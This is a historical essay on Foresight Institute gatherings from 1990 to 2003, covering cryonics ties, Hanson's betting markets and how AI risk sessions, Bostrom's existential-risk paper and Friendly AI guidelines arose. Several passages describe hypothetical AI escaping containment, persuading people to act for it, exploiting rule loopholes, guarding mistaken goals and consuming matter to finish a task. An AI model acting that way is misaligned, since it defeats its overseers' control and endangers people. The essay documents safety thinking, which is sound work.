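Jones is the clearest example of someone who changed employers. In the winter of 1992–93 she organized two experiments in which an Alcor team replaced a dog's blood with a cold solution, as practice for human patients. The second dog's heart started beating again during rewarming, but the dog died. Five years later she was on Foresight's staff and arranged Drexler's interview with Alcor's magazine. In February 1999 she, Drexler, Merkle and Peterson took part in the Monterey workshop that drafted Foresight's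 safety guidelines for nanotechnology.

The overlap may have extended, less visibly, to volunteers. Jones thanked a Dan Spitzer, among others, for giving up Saturdays to the dog experiments, and someone of that name appears on the topics list for Foresight's May 2000 gathering.

### The gathering of May 2000

The topics list in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) includes a session called "Life Extension: Let's not be the last generation to die". For the session, Foresight listed Peter Voss, who also had sessions on AI, and tentatively listed Martin Edelstein, an entrepreneur.

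One part of the session was about fairness. If every type of tissue needed its own anti-ageing drug, treatment would be expensive, and the richest 1% might for some years live considerably longer than the poorest half of the population. Participants were to look for ways to handle the resulting anger. In the other part, people "serious about life extension" would go through the risks in their own lives and discuss how to reduce them. Cryonics was listed here as a practical step, along with diet, exercise, investment and choosing where to live. The organizers apparently assumed that guests already understood why someone would want cryonics and would ask how to arrange it well.

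Before the weekend, Chamberlain posted a notice on Foresight's new discussion site saying that Alcor's website now carried a 1988 short story in which nanotechnology wakes people from cryonic storage. Foresight published the notice next to Yudkowsky's announcement of "Coding a Transhuman AI". Chamberlain had asked for comments from several people who would be at the Palo Alto gathering "or should be", and they were already arguing in a flurry of email about the definition of virtual reality.

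Several people on the programme later supported cryonics in public. By early 2006 more than 60 scientists, doctors and ethicists had signed an open letter that called cryonics a legitimate, science-based activity. They included Merkle, Minsky, Hanson, Bostrom and the nanotechnologist J. Storrs Hall, all of whom Foresight had listed for sessions in May 2000. Those who signed did not necessarily plan to be frozen.

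Cryonicists had been holding their own events since before Foresight Institute's gatherings began, and nanotechnologists attended Alcor's. When Alcor held a conference at Asilomar, California, probably in 2000, Foresight posted a link to a press report on it. According to the report, Drexler attended and Alcor was storing 38 dead people. Foresight's editor added that the preferred term was "temperaturely-challenged". Alcor's *Cryonics* (2002) covered the next conference in the series and printed a dialogue between Drexler and Ray Kurzweil.

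### Who influenced whom

The acknowledgements of *Engines of Creation* are the best evidence that the groups were already connected. Wowk counted almost 10% of the reviewers named there as cryonicists, at a time when fewer than 100 people in the world had signed up for cryonics. That share is too high to be chance, so Drexler must have been looking for cryonicists, or they for him, before the book came out and before Foresight existed to introduce them.

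After that, ideas travelled mainly from nanotechnology to cryonics. Cryonicists had always needed a repair technology, and Drexler gave them one with quantitative estimates. In May 1985, shortly before the Tahoe festival, the editors of Alcor's *Cryonics* printed a paper on nanoengineering and hoped to publish more, particularly on repairing freezing injury. *Cell Repair Technology* (Wowk 1988) based a general account of future medicine on nanotechnology. Strout thought that many people would never have signed up without the hope of nanotechnology. At the end of 1989, 150 Alcor members had arrangements to be frozen. By early 2006 the number was 773, although publicity and better procedures could also account for some of that growth.

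People and money also went from cryonics to nanotechnology. Jones moved from Alcor to Foresight, and in 2004 Alcor gave $20,000 to Foresight's sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, for Freitas's research on medical robots.

Drexler also thought that cryonics could help Foresight's cause. People who expect to be frozen and revived have a personal stake in how the next century turns out, even if the technology arrives more slowly than they hope, and he wanted that stake to make them think more seriously about the long-term future. Some founders of AI risk organizations were also cryonicists, so the same motive may have influenced people outside nanotechnology.

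The meetings could still have mattered for people who believed cryonics would work but had never done the paperwork. When Cheney asked Drexler why he had finally signed up, Drexler joked that he was only following the herd, since "all my friends are signed up for cryonics", and then gave more serious reasons. But many of his friends came to the gatherings, and by 1998 he and Peterson both wore the tags.

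## Prediction markets at the gatherings

In October 1996, guests wrote their forecasts for the Feynman Grand Prize on their badges without staking any money. From May 1999, they could bet money on the same question. The market followed Robin Hanson's design for idea futures, which he had worked out about ten years earlier, before he became an economist.

### How bets turn into odds

Suppose a coupon sells for 30 cents and pays $1 if someone wins the prize by a certain year, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% values the coupon at 50 cents, so they expect to gain 20 cents by buying it. A trader who thinks the chance is only 10% can pay 70 cents for the opposite coupon, which pays $1 if nobody wins by then. That coupon is worth 90 cents to this trader, who also expects to gain 20 cents. In general, someone who believes the probability is p and buys at price q expects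 to gain p − q per coupon.

Each purchase moves the price toward the buyer's own estimate, until nobody who disagrees with the price wants to keep betting. A price of 30 cents then stands for a 30% chance.

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) explained how strangers could trade without trusting each other. For $1, a bank would sell a pair of coupons, one paying $1 if a claim is true and the other $1 if it is false. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk. The buyer keeps one coupon and sells the other.

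When a claim won't be settled for decades, the wait lowers the coupon's price and makes the claim look less likely than traders think it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that savings grow by 7% a year. A dollar due in 20 years is then worth about 26 cents today, so a coupon with an even chance of paying a dollar would sell for about 13 cents, and a reader would mistake that for a 13% chance. Hanson suggested investing the stakes, for example in shares, so that traders would lose nothing on average by waiting.

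### Where the proposal came from

Hanson left graduate school in Chicago in 1984 to join a community of technologists who expected a future full of nanotechnology and AI. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, a 1995 history of the project, he was most attracted by their plan for a hypertext publishing system, later funded as Xanadu, in which readers could easily find every criticism of a document. In 1988 he began to doubt that plan and looked for other ways to improve public argument. Hanson's 1996 web page, *Idea Futures*, dates his alternative to that autumn.

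He soon tried it out. Midas Oracle, a website about prediction markets, lists a market on who would win a poker party on 24 January 1989. That April he started one at Xanadu's office on whether cold fusion worked. Overcoming Bias' *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* describes how 18 people traded on a sheet of paper on the common-room wall, and how the price fell slowly to 7% by May 1990. The next market was on whether Xanadu would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. It opened at about 70%, but Xanadu lost its corporate backing in 1992 and still hadn't delivered the product when Deng died. A former employee commented that the active traders were all software developers, who could see how the programming was going but knew little about the parent company.

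Hanson had a written version of the proposal by March 1989, and the Foresight Institute held its first conference that October, so no Foresight meeting could have produced it. But people around Foresight helped him. He thanked friends connected with Xanadu and named Drexler, Mark Miller and Phil Salin as particularly influential. He also signed the 1990 paper as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute.

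He presented that paper at a conference on gambling in London in the summer of 1990. Foresight's newsletter seems to have printed the idea first, in November, since the London paper did not come out in a book until 1992. The newsletter article, in *Foresight Update No 10* (1990), offers betting markets as an alternative to the fact forums that Kantrowitz had invented and Drexler had recommended. Hanson objected that debates favour articulate people and that a forum might not find enough knowledgeable, impartial jurors. In a market, anyone could correct the consensus by betting against it.

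His example in the newsletter was a claim that someone would build a nanoassembler by 2005. He specified a device of less than one cubic millimetre that could run ordinary computer programs and copy itself within a year, and judges would decide the question in 2010. Three readers wrote in, and the next issue printed his reply. Foresight thus gave the idea an early audience through its newsletter rather than its gatherings.

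The idea also arose outside this circle. The economist Edward Leamer had proposed something similar in 1986. Hanson discovered this only some years later and acknowledged it in *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal* on Overcoming Bias. John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, which Hanson cited in 1990, imagines widespread betting on science and technology.

### The Foresight Exchange was a separate project

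The Foresight Exchange, the best-known idea futures market of the 1990s, had no formal tie to the Foresight Institute. In its material for the May 2000 gathering, the institute described the exchange as "not affiliated" but recommended it to guests as a place to see idea futures in practice.

Hanson published a shortened version of his proposal in *Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine, in 1992. *Idea Futures*, as the article was also called, opens with the question of whether cryonics is technically feasible. In 1994 David McFadzean showed the article to a discussion group that met weekly in a bar at the University of Calgary in Canada. Two members, Sean Morgan and Mark James, turned the idea into the exchange, a web game in which people bet play money on claims they could write themselves. Hanson sent advice and old code by email, but by the following April he had not yet met the group in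 person.

Midas Oracle's *HISTORY* (2007) dates the game's founding to 22 September 1994. The next day the developers announced a test version on the Extropians list, and by April 1995 the game had over 600 members. It was originally called Idea Futures, and The Times of India (1998) dates its renaming to autumn 1996.

Members of the email lists were using the exchange to bet on nanotechnology before the gatherings had a market. In late 1998, a list member who signed himself Hal described a claim he had created about the Feynman Grand Prize, and added that the institute and the exchange were unrelated. The claim would pay more the later someone won the prize, on a scale from 2000 to 2100, and its price corresponded to a win in the early 2020s.

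The institute and the exchange had people in common. Ken Kittlitz, who co-founded the exchange and later administered it, helped members use the institute's own market in May 2000. Hanson helped too, as did Chris Hibbert, who had commented on Hanson's 1990 paper.

### The members' market

Foresight set up its market at the "Group Genius" gathering of May 1999. Only Senior Associates could trade, and they opened accounts by sending a cheque to the office. The institute put the money into a fund that tracked the S&P 500, which was Hanson's suggested solution to the problem of long waits.

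Faults in the software kept members from using it in the months after the gathering. Foresight Institute's *Program 1999 Fall Foresight Weekend* (1999) still lists the market for that September, in a half-hour session called "Time for Toys" that also included PayPal demonstrations. By May 2000 Foresight expected to keep the market open all year.

The Foresight Institute published the odds after the May 2000 gathering and compared them with those from a year earlier. In each range, the lower figure is the highest bid for a coupon paying 100, and the higher figure is the lowest asking price.

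| Claim | After May 1999 | After May 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman Grand Prize awarded by 2010 | 15–18% | 25–30% |
| Feynman Grand Prize awarded by 2015 | 30–40% | 40–50% |
| Feynman Grand Prize awarded by 2020 | 60–65% | 65–75% |
| Reliable computing elements made by protein synthesis by 2015 | 81–94% | 50–60% |
| World economy doubles in five years, 2025–30 | 30–38% | 25–50% |
| First intelligence in a computer is an upload | – | 52–55% |
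| An upload happens before 2030 | – | 20–60% |

The prize claims caused the most argument. At the 2000 gathering, someone who thought an award likely by 2010 and almost certain by 2015 bought every coupon on offer for less than 90. Other members quickly bid the prices back down. Hanson meant a market to deal with a confident minority this way, but the episode also shows how little money it took to move the odds. Members added only $1,300 that weekend to a market with at least seven claims.

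Nobody won the prize by 2020. That alone doesn't prove the traders were unreasonable, since an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen three times in ten. But everyone in this market was a donor to an institute that expected nanotechnology to succeed, and sceptical chemists could not bet against them. Hanson thought in 1996 that the odds in play-money web markets were often too optimistic.

Hanson wrote the claim about the world economy, the closest the market came to a bet on the Singularity. He estimated that the economy normally doubles in about 15 years, growing roughly 4.7% a year. Doubling in five years would require growth of almost 15% a year, which he thought would signal a fundamental change.

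Foresight introduced the two uploading claims of May 2000 as claims on "how and when AI will appear", but neither put a date on AI that programmers build without copying a brain. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Expanded Topics List* (2000) argues, in its notes for that weekend's session on uploading, that AI would be much easier than uploading and would therefore come first. That makes the 52–55% on the first claim surprising too. A member who agreed with the notes could have bet against the claim for about 48 cents per dollar of possible payout, and someone 90% sure that AI would come first would have expected to gain 42 cents per dollar. The bet would probably have paid off, because programmers have since built very capable AI and nobody has uploaded a person.

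None of the published claims were about whether AI would be dangerous, and betting markets work poorly for the worst outcomes. Hanson noted in 1990 that few people would bet that technology would soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it, because the winnings would be worthless to them. A bet on human extinction has a similar problem, since nobody would be left to collect.

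### Attempts at a bigger market

At the same gathering, Hanson led a session called "Game Theory and Idea Futures, Prospects and Problems", with Hibbert and Kittlitz assigned to take notes. The plan was to review recent theory and applications and then discuss strategy. In *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, an email sent nine days after the weekend ended, Hanson (2000) mentions two sessions on economics and says that he spent the rest of his formal time on idea futures, but most enjoyed talking to people outside the sessions.

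The main obstacle was the law, since betting was illegal in most of the world. Hanson complained in 1996 that American futures regulators demanded an expensive review and a physical trading pit. They also saw no point in a market unless many people needed it to insure against a loss. Tom Bell, a law professor who had written a paper on idea futures in 1997, took up the subject at the next gathering. Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000) schedules his talk for 9 September and describes idea futures as deserving support but as something "to which the law is not currently friendly". Bell later examined the legality of markets in scientific claims in *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future* (2002), drawing heavily on Hanson.

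By the spring of 2002 Kittlitz wanted to reach people beyond Foresight's members. Foresight Institute's *Special Interest Group (SIG) Meetings* (2002) lists a two-hour dinner on 27 April at which he would discuss strategies for a real-money market with the same goals as the institute's but more participants and higher investment limits. Bell was to be there to help with the legal questions.

### Did the habit reach AI risk circles?

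People who work on AI risk often state their forecasts as probabilities, and many are interested in prediction markets, but they probably did not get either habit from the gatherings. Subscribers to the Extropians list had heard about a working market more than four years before Foresight had one. From November 1994, the Calgary game automatically posted its current odds to public newsgroups, where anyone with an internet connection could read them, while only donors could trade in Foresight's market. The people discussing AI at the gatherings also did not regularly use odds. The notes for the May 2000 session on runaway AI assume that human-level AI was likely within 5 to 30 years, but give no probability for that range or for a bad outcome.

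Hanson himself is a more plausible link. He had debated the Singularity online in 1998 and later blogged alongside Yudkowsky, bringing his interest in markets with him. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, listed among its publications Hanson's *The policy analysis market* (2007), about an attempt to use prediction markets for public policy. *Prediction market*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded, credits Hanson with running the first corporate prediction market, at Xanadu.

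Yudkowsky may have seen Foresight's market in use. In a mailing-list post, *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, Grigg (2000) expected him to attend in May 2000. But Foresight's account of the market does not mention him, and names only the three people who helped with the software. The evidence better fits an interest shared by people who already read the same mailing lists than a habit learned at the gatherings. At the April 2002 gathering, members had to choose between Kittlitz's dinner on real-money markets and Yudkowsky's session on reaching a safer Singularity, because both began at six o'clock.

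## How AI risk came onto the programme, 2000 to 2003

The Foresight Institute's October 1996 schedule had no session on AI. For May 2000, the institute listed more than 60 topics, about six of them mainly about machine intelligence. By 2001, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were bringing unfinished work on AI and human extinction to the gatherings. At this stage, several people who thought AI could be dangerous also wanted it to arrive sooner.

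### May 2000: "Confronting Singularity"

*Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), Foresight Institute's announcement for the weekend, lists AI as one of nine themes, along with uploading, nanoweapons and patent abuse. Foresight disagreed with people who thought a Singularity would make every forecast useless. It wanted its guests to work out what they could know about that future and to influence it early.

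Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, was responsible for the session "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". In the session notes, which he presumably wrote, guests were asked to assume that machines could match human intelligence and self-awareness, and that this would probably happen within 5 to 30 years, perhaps by accident. Such a machine could redesign itself better than people could, and each improvement would help it make the next one. It could also rewrite its main goals. It would be hard to contain, because even if it could not act directly, it might persuade someone to act for it.

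Voss had no engineering solution. He suggested asking what morality a rational AI would arrive at, how its surroundings would affect its view of humans, and whether built-in motives similar to emotions would keep directing its choice of goals. The first question may have no single answer, because rationality helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't determine what they should be. Yudkowsky was still working this out, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to sometime between 2000 and 2003.

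Voss was also scheduled for a session on how to build AI. He distinguished "knowledge intelligence", which people enter by hand into databases and expert systems, from "learning intelligence", the ability to gather information and acquire new skills without help. He recommended learning as the neglected route to general-purpose AI, although he doubted that anyone could control such a machine. He also thought progress on learning would reduce the need for hand-entered knowledge.

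J. Storrs Hall's session was titled "Machine Rights", but its notes are about machine ethics. According to the notes, building superhuman sociopaths would be "a blatantly stupid thing to do". Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics put human welfare first, but Asimov came to see that intelligent robots would find loopholes in them. Companies already hire clever people to get around tax laws, and a much cleverer machine would do the same to rules it didn't want to follow. The solution proposed in the notes is to give machines a sense of right and wrong, so that they would want to behave well. Philosophers can't agree on what ethics is, but Hall hoped that a new theory of how people come to know right from wrong would help.

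For a session on robotics, Foresight tentatively listed Minsky as the main speaker and assigned Bostrom to record the results. Bostrom, who had published a paper in 1998 on the arrival of superintelligence, may have written the notes. The notes divide AI into hardware, software and input and output devices, and treat the devices as trivial. One estimate of the hardware needed to match a brain was 10^14 operations per second, and another was 10^17. Computers would take 15 years to cover that factor of 1,000 if they doubled in speed every 18 months. Nanotechnology promised hardware that would exceed either estimate. It might also help with software, by allowing researchers to scan a working brain closely enough to copy its methods. The notes leave open whether a human-level AI would improve itself explosively or run into diminishing returns.

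This session made AI a natural subject for a nanotechnology institute, since anyone who expected molecular machines also had reason to expect very powerful computers. The notes on uploading add a reason to worry, because if uploading would not let people keep up with AI, it became more important to find out whether AI would be benign or obedient.

Most of the later arguments about AI risk appear in these notes in some form, including those about self-improvement, the difficulty of containment and the problem of choosing goals. The notes also drew on older work. The novelist Vernor Vinge published his essay on the Singularity in 1993, and the estimate of 10^14 came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Atkins, who would soon become Yudkowsky's co-founder, wrote a report on the weekend.

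### Bill Joy's part

At the 1989 conference, Bill Joy struggled to imagine what anyone would do with a trillion processors. By 2000 he was worried about how such computing power might be used. In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the April issue of *Wired*, he warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could copy themselves and escape control, and proposed giving up the most dangerous research.

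Foresight invited him to its gathering. The notice that Grigg forwarded on 27 April lists him among the expected guests, and Foresight tentatively listed him for a session called "Trust and Security", about whether people who debug a human-level AI should take the Hippocratic Oath. Foresight Institute's *Senior Associates at Work and/or Play* (2000), a page of photographs from the weekend, includes one of him. The photograph is good evidence that he came, but not that he led the session on AI.

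Joy's documented contribution was to the safety of nanotechnology. Although he wanted some research stopped, he helped to write Foresight's guidelines for continuing it. The group that had drafted them at Monterey in February 1999 was still debating whether to publish them when his essay appeared. According to the Foresight Institute, it invited Joy to discuss the draft in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Because insurers have to pay for accidents, they would charge careless developers more, which gives developers a financial reason to be careful. The published version has a weaker form of this idea, in which companies that certify their compliance could get a discount on their premiums.

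Joy's essay came out early enough to influence the programme, but it is unclear whether it helped put AI there. The notes for Voss's and Hall's sessions and for the robotics session don't mention it. The organizers did put his proposal up for discussion, though, as one planning group was to consider whether society should embrace new technologies or "relinquish" some of them, which was Joy's word.

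### September 2000: a plan to make AI happen sooner

By the next gathering, Yudkowsky had an institute to represent. The Foresight Institute scheduled him for 3:45 p.m. on Sunday 10 September, with 20 minutes to speak and 10 for questions. It told members that he had a plan to make machine intelligence happen sooner, "because in his view we need it right now". John Smart, who ran a group called SingularityWatch, had the slot before him and argued for taking the Singularity seriously. Minsky was the probable speaker after Yudkowsky, on the state of AI.

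Neil Jacobstein, who had helped draft the nanotechnology guidelines, was scheduled to speak that morning about preventing accidents and abuse. Members who stayed all day would have heard the case for nanotechnology safety rules, which were meant to give the technology's benefits time to arrive, and later the case for developing AI faster.

Foresight wrote the description of Yudkowsky's talk and may have left out what he planned to say about safety. His institute's stated purpose was already to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, but he had not yet written much about how to make an AI friendly. That September he took a break from his long paper "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he expected to be a small supplement called "Friendly AI". It took eight months and grew to more than twice the length of the rest of the paper. This was his first major work on safety. He began it in the same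 month as the talk, but the timing doesn't show that the gathering prompted it.

### April 2001: the Singularity Institute's evening session

Yudkowsky released a preliminary version of "Friendly AI" on 18 April 2001, two days before the next gathering opened. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he had also released versions of "Coding a Transhuman AI" on the day before each of the two gatherings in 2000. Three such releases in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the gatherings probably influenced when he published. In *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, Yudkowsky told Foresight's readers that he hoped to discuss the new paper with them that weekend. Foresight identified him in the post as a Senior Associate, so he was a paying member as well as a speaker.

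He claimed that the design would keep working even if the AI rewrote its own goals or stopped depending on people. This was an answer to the problem Voss had posed a year earlier. An AI that wants to benefit people would judge any proposed change to its goals by whether it would benefit people, and would reject a change that made it harmful. By the same reasoning, if the programmers give the AI slightly wrong goals, it may protect the mistake just as firmly, unless it also understands what they meant.

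Most of the weekend had nothing to do with AI risk. According to the timetable (Foresight Institute, 2001), Drexler opened both days with talks on nanotechnology and computing, followed by workshops in four tracks, with groups of at most ten. The Singularity Institute's session took place on Saturday from 5:15 to 6:15 p.m., after the organizers had dismissed everyone for dinner. Smart's SingularityWatch had an hour at 10 p.m. on both Friday and Saturday.

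At that time, the institute wanted to write an AI as well as make one safe. Leitl (2001), in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, forwarded an email that Yudkowsky had written to a journalist the day before the gathering. Yudkowsky complained that people were angry with the institute for having no code. He said it was begging for the money to start writing some and, in the meantime, doing what it could to make the Singularity safer. Potential donors at a gathering were therefore an audience for both projects.

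### Bostrom's talk and the paper that came out of it

Bostrom spoke at the same gathering on "Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". The Future of Humanity Institute gives the venue as Stanford University, but Bostrom said he gave the talk in a special-interest group, one of the weekend's side meetings. The timetable lists only three of these, all about the Singularity. He may have spoken at one of them, or at a meeting the organizers added later.

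Bostrom quickly developed the talk into a paper. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered Foresight's readers a "beefed-up version" of his presentation and wondered whether it could become a Foresight white paper. On 12 May, three weeks after the gathering, he sent the Extropians list the abstract and a link. This email, Bostrom (2001), *Existential Risks*, already has the main title of the journal article, Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*.

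The article defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The four odd words in the talk's title became its categories:

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters that cause extinction.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently prevent them from developing into "posthumans", beings with much greater abilities and longer lives.
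- **Shrieks** lead to a posthuman world that contains only a narrow part of what would have been desirable.
- **Whimpers** are slow declines in which a posthuman civilization gradually loses almost everything worth valuing.

The two abstracts share the same basic concept but differ in one substantial way. In May 2001 Bostrom wrote about threats to the potential of "human civilization". In 2002 he wrote about the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which seems to leave room for a good future whose inhabitants are no longer human.

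Bostrom's article ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. The shrieks also included a case where a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals without killing everyone. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

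The acknowledgements connect the article directly to Foresight. Bostrom thanked the audience at the April 2001 session for its comments. He also thanked Atkins, Hanson and Freitas, who had reviewed Foresight's nanotechnology guidelines, and mentioned discussions with Joy and with Pat Parker, a participant in the Monterey workshop. He cited the guidelines when he explained how engineers could prevent nanotechnology accidents.

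This is the best documented case of a gathering contributing to the early literature on existential risk. The gathering gave Bostrom a chance to present the argument to an audience that could criticize it. The acknowledgements don't show what he changed as a result, and he had also asked for comments on Foresight's website. He was already interested in the subject before that weekend, and he drew heavily on the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 book about human extinction.

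In the article, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's draft of April 2001 for further analysis. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), describes an AI that does the same thing to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

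Bostrom used the example to show how a mistake in setting goals could kill everyone. Yudkowsky had an imagined sceptic raise it, and replied that everyone in the audience already recognizes such behaviour as unfriendly. He argued that if an AI could fully understand the judgement people use to recognize this, programmers might not need to compromise between safety and usefulness. Bostrom cited a draft that anyone could read online, so the shared example does not show that the two men discussed it in Palo Alto.

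### 2002 and 2003: "swifter and safer"

In April 2002 the Foresight Institute gave Yudkowsky half an hour on Saturday evening for "Reaching for a Swifter and Safer Singularity", a title that included both of his aims. His subject was what people could do immediately to bring about the Singularity. He was interested in projects that affected it directly, rather than technological progress in general. He and Smart then each took a group to dinner.

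Bostrom's article contains a careful version of the case for speed. He doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought that people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against other dangers, which he called "differential technological development". He thought that superintelligence was worth getting early because it could advise on policy and help to build defences against nanotechnology weapons. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, and humanity would have to face its risks eventually either way.

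This argument for developing AI quickly depends on the assumption that extra time would not make it much safer. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing disaster whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology has a 20% chance unless a superintelligence already exists to provide defences. If AI comes first, the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. But if the extra years allow researchers to reduce the risk from AI to 10%, the total falls to 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%, and waiting is slightly better. Yudkowsky's own work on Friendly AI was an attempt to make AI safer, and he had needed eight months just to draft the first proposal.

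Hall brought the subject back to the main programme in 2002. *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs* (Angelica, 2002) reported that he would preview a book called *Ethics for Machines*. He promised to show which parts of a human-level AI already existed, and which would give it a conscience good enough that people might trust its motives. The main programme also had a session on long-term bets, including one between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation.

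In May 2003 Yudkowsky was again a main speaker, with a talk called "Foundations of Order". KurzweilAI (2003) listed eleven issues for the weekend, and the tenth was "Is AI a potential problem and if so, how do we manage it?" Most of the others were about nanotechnology, which by then faced calls for a moratorium.

| Gathering | AI or Singularity session | Place in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Voss, Hall, Minsky and Bostrom, and others | Ordinary workshops |
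| September 2000 | Smart, Yudkowsky, Minsky (probable) | Main talks, Sunday afternoon |
| April 2001 | Singularity Institute | Side session, Saturday 5:15 p.m. |
| April 2001 | SingularityWatch | Side sessions, Friday and Saturday 10 p.m. |
| April 2001 | Bostrom | Side session, time unknown |
| April 2002 | Yudkowsky | Side session, Saturday 6 p.m. |
| April 2002 | Smart; Kurzweil | Side sessions, Friday and Saturday 10 p.m. |
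| April 2002 | Hall; Kurzweil | Main programme |
| May 2003 | Yudkowsky | Main speakers |

Most of the discussion of AI in 2001 took place in evening side sessions, which were still common in 2002 but not in 2000 or 2003. Attending could mean giving up time for dinner or sleep, so the people who came were probably already interested. The sessions were therefore better suited to helping enthusiasts find each other than to winning over Foresight's ordinary members.

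### Two sets of guidelines

Foresight published its nanotechnology guidelines on 14 June 2000. The Singularity Institute published the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" one year later, on 14 June 2001, and *Creating Friendly AI*, the book that explained them, the next day. The similar titles suggest that the institute had Foresight's document in mind, and the shared date may be deliberate too. Both organizations took the unusual step of writing safety rules for technologies that did not exist yet.

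The contents are less alike. The table compares the Foresight Institute's clauses with the closest points in the AI guidelines and in the book.

| Subject | Foresight, 2000 | Singularity Institute, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Discourage mutation and evolution; encrypt blueprints so that a copying error makes them useless | Expect the AI to change, including its highest goals, and to tell valid changes from mistakes |
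| Designers' errors | Make copied information error-free | Have the AI consider how its programmers made it and what they intended |
| Outside control | Make devices depend on artificial fuel or broadcast signals; give them termination dates | Assume that nobody can forcibly constrain the AI |
| Records | Make replicating systems keep audit trails | Give the AI's hardware a "flight recorder" |
| Law | Use legal liability and self-regulation now, with enforceable rules later | Oppose regulation |
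| Bans | Avoid them, because violators would gain an advantage | Oppose giving up the technology |

The rows on change and outside control show opposite approaches for molecular machines and self-improving AI. A molecular machine can do its job by making the same product over and over, so engineers can make it safer by preventing it from changing. A self-improving AI has to change to do its job, and it may become clever enough to defeat any lock its makers design.

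The institute did keep one way to slow an AI down. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a "controlled ascent", a temporary delay while the programmers catch up with an AI that is ready to improve itself very fast. This delay works only if the AI agrees to the programmers' request to wait, whereas a nanotechnology device that needs a broadcast signal stops without one, whatever its goals.

In a mailing-list exchange in July 2001, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg grouped "pre-programmed friendliness" with locks and encryption as ways to prevent certain actions. Yudkowsky objected to the word "pre-programmed" because he expected a Friendly AI to absorb human ways of thinking about what is right, which he thought a list of forbidden actions could not do.

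The two organizations had similar reasons for rejecting bans. Foresight reasoned that if a ban were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% would develop the technology anyway. But Foresight was more open to using the law. It wanted liability and, where appropriate, criminal prosecution for misuse, and expected that later versions might lead to inspections and stiff penalties. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered both regulation and relinquishment harmful, and preferred to support some kinds of work selectively.

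Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked this position in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and choose their values, whatever the researchers wanted. Corporations would give them the goal of profit, and governments the goal of political and military power. He said that only a public movement that forced governments to regulate AI could protect everyone else. He was right that wealthy organizations would build the most powerful systems.

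He also complained that the institute's recommendations relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so that an organization could interpret them to suit itself. Foresight's guidelines also include vague phrases, such as "responsible actors", but several of their technical rules are easier to check. An inspector could check whether a device works without its artificial fuel, while nobody in 2001 had a test for whether an AI had understood its programmers' intentions.

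The Singularity Institute seems to have borrowed Foresight's idea of publishing guidelines early, but little of the engineering in them. It could have learned of the guidelines at a gathering, since Jacobstein and Yudkowsky were on the programme for the same Sunday in September 2000. The opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI* also carry a quotation praising the work from Drexler, as Foresight's chairman. But Yudkowsky could have read about the guidelines at home in Atlanta, because Ling (2000), in *Foresight Institute publishes guidelines for development of nanotechnology*, had sent the announcement to the Extropians list three days after it came out. Foresight's guidelines were themselves modelled on the rules for recombinant DNA research that the US National Institutes of Health had issued almost 25 years earlier.

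## What the mailing lists did in the same years

News of Foresight's guidelines reached the Extropians list within three days in June 2000 because the list already had a large audience for such news. Perry Metzger had started it in 1991, as Extropy Institute president Max More later confirmed. Its members were arguing about how fast superhuman AI would change the world, and what goals it would have, well before Foresight held sessions on either question. But the lists also had weaknesses, several of which Yudkowsky described while he was trying to start an institute.

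### Three lists and their rules

*An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list* reports that the older archive holds about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. *Extropians By Subject*, an index to one month of it, August 2000, lists 1,633 messages. Volume was very uneven in the early years. In 1993 traffic was so heavy that members tried rating each other's posts and limiting how many a person could send. Metzger had left by early 1994, and between 23 May and 3 June of that year 21 people posted only 24 messages.

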